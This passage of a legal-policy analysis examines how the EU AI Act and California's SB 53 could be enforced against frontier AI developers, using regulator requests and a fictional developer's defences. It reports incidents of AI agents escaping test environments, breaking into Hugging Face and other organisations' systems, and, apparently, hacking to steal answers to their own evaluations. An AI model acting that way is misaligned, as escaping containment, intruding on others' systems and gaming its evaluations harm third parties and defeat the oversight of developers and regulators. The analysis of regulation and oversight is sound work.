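| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model | Tools "reflecting the state of the art" | AI Office, then the EU courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | None in the article; the Code's measures must be proportionate to the risks | Same | Same |
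| AI Act, Article 55 | Report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Secure the model and its infrastructure | "Adequate" | Same | Same |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Mostly the developer's own wording | Attorney general, then the California courts | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | "Materially"; exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Same | Same |
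| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety framework | Mostly the developer's own wording | Attorney general, then the New York courts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU. A California court would have to find 600 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to reach the same sum.

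### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them from the viewpoint of a lawyer for AI developers. Supervision had been cooperative until August, but the requests showed that the Office expected developers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or complied in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

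According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office's questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Separately, the Office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers got no safety request because the Office had already been in close dialogue with them.

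If a company does not reply, the Commission can issue a second request, after which the company risks a fine. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that misleading answers and blocked evaluations are also punishable in themselves. These breaches may well produce the first fines, because the rules against them contain no difficult qualifier. The Commission would have to prove only that an answer was missing or wrong, not what the state of the art was.

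Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Office can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. The access must match the objectives of the evaluation, which is a proportionality limit on the regulator. In urgent cases the Commission can block a model from the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens proceedings. Developers have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

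As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any developer by early December. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Agents that left the test environment

The requests followed a series of incidents in which AI agents entered real outside systems during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Google disclosed a similar case in September. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests.

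Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which repeats much of the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. He thinks the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that calling an escaped agent "put into service" is "a bit of a stretch".

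A Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to the same report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its position does not seem entirely settled. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes an earlier Commission statement that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

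Scannell can rely on the exclusion and on the structure of the Act, most of which depends on a product reaching the market. The ordinary tests for whether a model is covered do not include an accident's effect on the market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duties started only on the day of release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this helps the Commission less than it appears to, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, which does not describe an escape.

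Much may depend on which model escaped. The Code's definition of "model" covers different versions of the same model, including those with few safeguards. If a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in the EU, the Commission would have a good case, at least if the company had signed the Code. If the model had never been on the market, the exclusion is much harder to avoid. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

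Incident reporting raises the same problem. Soares also reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. California defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception of the developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that enters another company's computers and hurts nobody would often fall outside this definition.

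If the Commission does have jurisdiction, it will have to decide what to demand. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problems. The developer could answer that the restriction fails the necessity step of the proportionality test because closer monitoring would be enough. The Commission's best evidence would be the incidents, because existing monitoring had not contained the agents.

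The American responses that Bot Mutiny lists use older, more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The non-profit could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

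### Who can judge the forefront?

To show that a developer fell short of the state of the art, an enforcer needs staff who know what the state of the art is. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had supported a target of 100 staff for that unit and 200 for everyone implementing the Act. They also warned that nobody in the Office was assigned to follow frontier developments, because its staff were always working to urgent deadlines. They wanted the Office to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by approaching leading experts directly and paying them far more than normal government salaries.

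The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June to help the Office, which has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how far developers can monitor their models, and self-improving AI. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the experts warned that leading developers had inadequate safety and cybersecurity practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

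The Office faces political as well as staffing constraints. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs in the summer after Brussels fined Google $1 billion under a different law, and most of the developers with systemic-risk duties are American. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs, including the power to recall dangerous models, but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

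## A worked example: an AI developer's defences tested against the record

No court has ruled on the frontier AI duties yet, so the best guide to their qualifiers is how courts and regulators have interpreted similar words in other laws. This section uses an invented case to make the comparison concrete.

Brackwell, a fictional company, has an annual turnover of €2 billion and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In March 2027 it is ready to sell a new model. In a cheap in-house test, the model is told where to look for a security flaw and has to exploit it. It succeeds in 70% of the tasks, compared with 40% for the previous model. Brackwell's head of security recommends in writing an independent evaluation of whether the model can carry out realistic attacks from start to finish. An outside laboratory offers to do this in eight weeks for €4 million. The managers decline and release the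 model. Three months later, criminals use it to break into software that many hospitals share. The losses, including a value for the harm to patients, come to €400 million.

The attack alone does not prove that Brackwell broke the law, just as the theft of data from the Bulgarian tax agency did not prove that the agency's security was inadequate. But the Commission does not have to show that the evaluation would have prevented the attack, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models whether or not harm follows. If the Commission opens proceedings, rules it adopted in 2026 allow Brackwell to see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings. Brackwell raises six defences.

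### The evaluation cost too much

The gross disproportion formula from British safety law gives a spending limit equal to the value of the risk removed multiplied by a disproportion factor.

The laboratory's fee is €4 million. Brackwell expects the model to earn €5 million in profit a week, so an eight-week delay would postpone €40 million. British inspectors do not treat oil that stays in the ground as lost production, and similarly, most of Brackwell's customers would still buy the model eight weeks later. If Brackwell can prove that it would permanently lose a tenth of the €40 million to competitors, the evaluation costs €8 million in total.

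To value the benefit, suppose the evaluation would have halved the probability of an attack on this scale. The table uses the two factors that British nuclear inspectors take as starting points, one for low risks to the public and one for high risks.

| Probability of the attack without the evaluation | Value of the risk removed | Spending limit, factor 2 | Spending limit, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
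| 1 in 10 | €20m | €40m | €200m |
| 1 in 100 | €2m | €4m | €20m |
| 1 in 1,000 | €0.2m | €0.4m | €2m |

Brackwell had to buy the evaluation if the probability was 1 in 10 and could refuse if it was 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, whether it had to buy depends on the factor. With a factor of 10, the evaluation becomes compulsory once the probability reaches 1 in 250, or about 1 in 45 if the whole €40 million counts as a cost.

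These figures cover only the attack that happened. If the evaluation would also have halved a 1 in 10,000 chance of a €40 billion disaster, that adds €2 million to every row. With a factor of 10, the limit in the bottom row rises to €22 million, and Brackwell can no longer refuse. A guess about an unprecedented disaster can therefore decide the case. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines gives a specific method for calculating risk. In a British criminal court, this uncertainty would count against Brackwell, because the employer has to prove that a measure was not reasonably practicable.

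The closest European precedent is Capita, where the argument about cost failed because the company was large and its own testers had warned it. The laboratory's fee is 0.2% of Brackwell's turnover, and Brackwell's own head of security wanted the evaluation.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applies the principle of proportionality to the tests a regulator may require. AI Office staff wrote it in a personal capacity with outside researchers. It proposes weighing the burden of a test against the size of the company, and considering how far the company caused its own constraints. Brackwell could have booked the laboratory while it was still training the model, which would have removed most of the delay. The tribunal similarly thought that Experian should have paid for its privacy notices gradually.

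Like the Code of Practice, they would accept a cheap test if the model clearly fails it, and call for more realistic ones otherwise. They illustrate this with three existing cybersecurity tests:

- HonestCyberEval gives the model the code that contains the flaw. It is cheap, and a failure is reassuring, but a success says little about real attacks.
- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but the evaluator has to set up and run several systems.
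- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws, with realistic attacks from start to finish, and appears to be the most expensive.

Brackwell stopped after a test of the first kind, although the result called for one of the others.

The developer's best argument would be that a lighter measure could have achieved the same result. If its own staff could have run the most demanding test for €500,000 and learned just as much, the principle of proportionality would probably prevent the Commission from insisting on the €4 million version. This argument does not help a company that ran neither version. Cost alone would very probably fail as a defence for a company this rich, but the result would be much harder to predict for a start-up with a turnover of €10 million.

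### Importing the British test into the AI Act

Some legal scholars want to read the British standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", into the AI Act. They start from the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must reduce the risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". No provider can remove every risk, so each needs a test for when to stop, and the British test of gross disproportion favours safety and has a long history.

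*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises the draft law's phrase "as far as possible" as too vague to be workable, and warns that it may encourage companies to "fudge" where they draw the line. It argues that a standard of reasonableness would make them justify the costs and benefits openly.

The strongest evidence against this is that the Commission rejected the same British idea for medical devices. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems require providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which is closer to the device rules than to the British test. Article 55 does not contain the words about acceptable risk, so a court would have to borrow them from another chapter.

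British inspectors also seldom need the formula, because they can rely on recognised good practice, which the AI industry mostly lacks. A European court would have to rely on arithmetic like the table's, and it probably will not adopt the test. Adopting it would usually soften the duty under EU law, because a company could then argue about cost where the text gives it no right to. A developer that did the calculation before release would still benefit from a record of its reasoning, which British Airways could not produce.

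### No competitor does it

In the BMW airbag case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that following industry custom is not enough. The Code of Practice likewise sets its benchmark above best practice. Common practice could still influence the fine, and it shows which measures are feasible.

The best evidence of common practice is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion.

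| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. Commitments to outside checks were especially weak. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet its evaluation methods. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest for letting third parties replicate their results, with 50% and 25%, but both kept some discretion over whether to do so. Brackwell's claim is therefore roughly accurate as a description of what companies promise.

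Common practice would make a poor legal benchmark, because it is low and the companies can lower it further. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them certain documents. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets it justify releasing a model on the ground that the model adds little to the risk competitors already create. If the law followed common practice, each company that weakened its framework would also weaken the other companies' legal duties.

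The peer ceiling would be a better benchmark. Every provision in it already exists somewhere, so a developer cannot easily call one impossible. But for 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may find it easier to make promises that nobody will test. The scores also measure documents, not conduct. They rest on judgment, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

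*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* gives a more favourable picture. It searched companies' documents for any precedent for the measures in a draft of the Code, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of them. The two results are compatible, since a vague sentence counts as a precedent but earns a low score. Together they suggest that a developer would often be wrong to argue that nobody takes a measure, but right to argue that few companies firmly commit to it. The defence would almost certainly not excuse a breach, but it has a fair chance of reducing the fine.

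### The state of the art is unsettled

The Bonn court cut 1&1's fine by about 90%, partly because no binding rules covered the company's call centre, but it upheld the infringement. Brackwell could hope for a similar result, but the written recommendation from its head of security makes it hard for Brackwell to claim that it did not know what careful testing required.

Whether the benchmark stays unsettled depends partly on the AI Office. The most detailed proposal for settling it is The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which the think tank published in May. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) wrote the underlying memo together with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. In their view, developers should not decide among themselves what the state of the art is. Anybody can advance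 it, including academics and campaign groups, if their evidence survives a check such as peer review or independent reproduction. A measure would have to meet three criteria:

1. **Availability.** Developers must be able to adopt the measure now. If publishing a method would be dangerous or would spoil the test, partial disclosure can be enough.
2. **Proportionality.** The measure must offer the best available trade-off between effectiveness and burden. Where risks are high or uncertain, a more expensive measure is justified.
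3. **Verifiability.** Outsiders must be able to check the claim that it works, through transparent documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results.

The independent evaluation meets the first criterion, since the laboratory had made an offer. German product liability law similarly counts a safer design only if it is ready for series production. The criterion would also fill a gap in the Code, because a technique that a rival had kept to itself could hardly count.

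The jump from 40% to 70% in the cheap test suggests an elevated risk, so the evaluation probably also meets the second criterion. Brackwell's best chance is to contest the third. If the laboratory had never published its method and nobody had reproduced its results, the company could fairly say that the evaluation was an expensive product of unknown quality.

Under the proposed procedure, experts would monitor where current methods fall short, and anyone could submit evidence for a better one. The AI Office would then decide, with help from its scientific panel where necessary, and tell developers what had changed. It would also keep a register of state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to sensitive details.

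A register would record when a practice became part of the state of the art. If it had listed independent cybersecurity evaluations before March 2027, Brackwell's defence would fail. Without an entry, the company can argue that it had no fair warning. However, developers might treat the register as the most they have to do and wait for the AI Office to add to it. Some of the experts who submit evidence also sell evaluations, so they may have a conflict of interest. Two people who co-wrote the memo also worked on the study of the twelve frameworks, so the two works are not entirely independent.

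### The law also aims to support innovation

In the American asbestos case, the requirement to choose the least burdensome rule helped to defeat the ban, while the innovation clause played no visible part. The AI Act has an innovation clause but no comparable limit on what the Commission may demand from developers of the most capable models. A court would almost certainly reject this defence if Brackwell relied only on the innovation clause.

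This defence would be stronger if Brackwell had replaced the outside evaluation with a new test of its own, such as an automated one that took two days. The Code encourages more efficient methods if they are at least as safe. Brackwell would then have to prove that its test was as good, so the defence would again depend on evidence.

Innovation arguments have more influence on legislators. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports that the EU agreed to cut back parts of the Act and postponed most obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, just as enforcement powers over general-purpose models were taking effect.

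### It followed the Code of Practice

The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. In *Baker v Quantum*, following an official code on noise also protected the employer.

But Brackwell did not follow the Code, which normally requires outside evaluators. It cannot use the exemption for developers that searched and found nobody qualified, because it had an offer. It also cannot use the exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, because a rise from 40% to 70% on a relevant test is more than a minor gain.

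If the score had instead risen only from 40% to 41%, and the previous model had qualified as a reference, Brackwell would have followed the Code in good faith. *Baker* would then support its defence, subject to the exception for employers that knew more than most. Brackwell could not safely rely on the exemption if its head of security had found a new kind of attack that the standard test missed.

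The AI Office's own conduct could also matter. EUbusiness reported that the Office would work closely with developers in the first year, particularly those that had signed the Code. If its staff had read Brackwell's safety framework and raised no objection, the company could cite that in its defence, as Experian did after it emerged that the British regulator had helped develop the privacy notice it later criticised. A developer that had followed the Code would probably escape a fine. That prediction is less certain than the others, because *Baker* is a British negligence case and no EU court has said how much weight the Code carries.

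### The fine is excessive

The maximum fine for Brackwell is 3% of its turnover, or €60 million. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the fines on Temu and AliExpress were less than a tenth of the maximum, if the limit applies to the whole group's revenue. The same proportion for Brackwell would be less than €6 million. AliExpress also got a discount because the law was new. In the data protection cases, every fine fell by more than two-thirds from the first figure.

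A fine of €6 million would be smaller than the €8 million that Brackwell saved by skipping the evaluation. The Commission would have good reason to set a higher fine, since under *ILVA*, the Danish furniture case, a fine must be large enough to deter the group that pays it. Brackwell could also challenge the decision in court, where the judges could increase the fine as well as reduce it. The final fine would very likely be well below €60 million, but there are too few decisions to say how far below.

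The company may fear other measures more than a fine. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September 2026 that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". If Brackwell had to take its model off the market for 12 weeks, it would lose €60 million in profit, as much as the maximum fine. Proportionality would protect it better here, because the Commission would have to show that no lighter measure, such as blocking certain requests, would be enough. Such measures also have practical limits. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that a company can respond by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another.

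### Where the comparison breaks down

The cases behind these predictions concern passwords, brakes, needles and phone chargers, which regulators understood fairly well. When the British regulator fined British Airways, it could cite its own published advice and an American standards body. No harmonised standard exists for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Mougan and colleagues list basic open questions, such as how much a test must reveal to be worth requiring and when two tests are equally effective. This weakens the duties, because the Commission will struggle to prove that a developer missed a benchmark that experts cannot yet describe.

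The developers also hold most of the expertise. In July, The Next Web counted 36 people in the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models. It also reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of those models, including Anthropic's Mythos. But expertise can count against a developer. In *Baker*, two of the larger textile companies lost the protection of the noise code because their managers understood the danger. An AI developer's staff will often be the first to understand a danger.

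EU judges usually give the Commission some discretion over complex technical questions. Mougan and colleagues trace this to a 1991 judgment on whether a Munich university had to pay customs duty on a Japanese electron microscope. The Court still declared the Commission's decision in that case invalid, partly because it was not satisfied that the Commission's expert advisers had the necessary scientific knowledge. The AI Office's staffing may therefore determine whether its decisions survive an appeal, as well as how many it makes.

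A new AI model has few comparable products and can be more capable than anything before it, so a normal level of risk is harder to define than for Temu's chargers, which either met a safety standard or failed it. Because there are few such products, the AI Office supervises only a handful of companies for these duties and can question each one more closely than Britain's data regulator, which has to supervise most of the economy.

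The possible harm is the difference that most strengthens the duties on paper. Under German nuclear law, the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be, and the Code refers to precaution where data are lacking. Mougan and colleagues accept that a regulator may keep requiring tests until it is adequately confident in the risk estimate. In practice, most of the fines in the record came after the damage, and a fine cannot repair a catastrophe. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own evaluation, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told The Next Web, "We got lucky this time." The useful powers will be those the Commission can use before release, and nobody has tested them yet.

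Political pressure mostly weakens the duties. The US table saw rule was dropped after the agency's leadership changed, and no court ruled on it. The Commission could also decide not to bring a case against an American developer, in which case no judge would interpret the qualifiers. A serious accident could reverse the pressure. Dozens of experts, think tanks and members of the European Parliament had already signed an open letter in July urging the AI Office to act as soon as concerns arise.

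The cases in the record also involve products that somebody chose to sell. If Brackwell's model had escaped during testing, the company could dispute whether the AI Act applied. It could also try to argue, under EU product liability law, that the product left its control against the company's will. In Soares's article, the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori questioned whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

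### The same release in California

Brackwell also sells the model in California, and its training run and revenue are large enough for the main duties of SB 53 to apply. The attorney general would start by reading Brackwell's own framework.

Suppose it says "we will commission an independent evaluation before every major release". The company has broken its promise, and the cost of the evaluation, its competitors' habits, the state of the art and the benefits of innovation are all irrelevant. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is much less than the evaluation would have cost. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is unclear on what counts as a violation, so the total could be higher if a court counted each broken commitment separately.

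If the framework instead says "we may commission independent evaluations as appropriate", Brackwell has probably complied. When it releases the model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it can truthfully answer that none did. Most of the twelve frameworks use similar wording for important decisions, such as whether to pause development. If Brackwell had made the firm promise, it could switch to the looser wording before its next release, as long as it published and justified the change.
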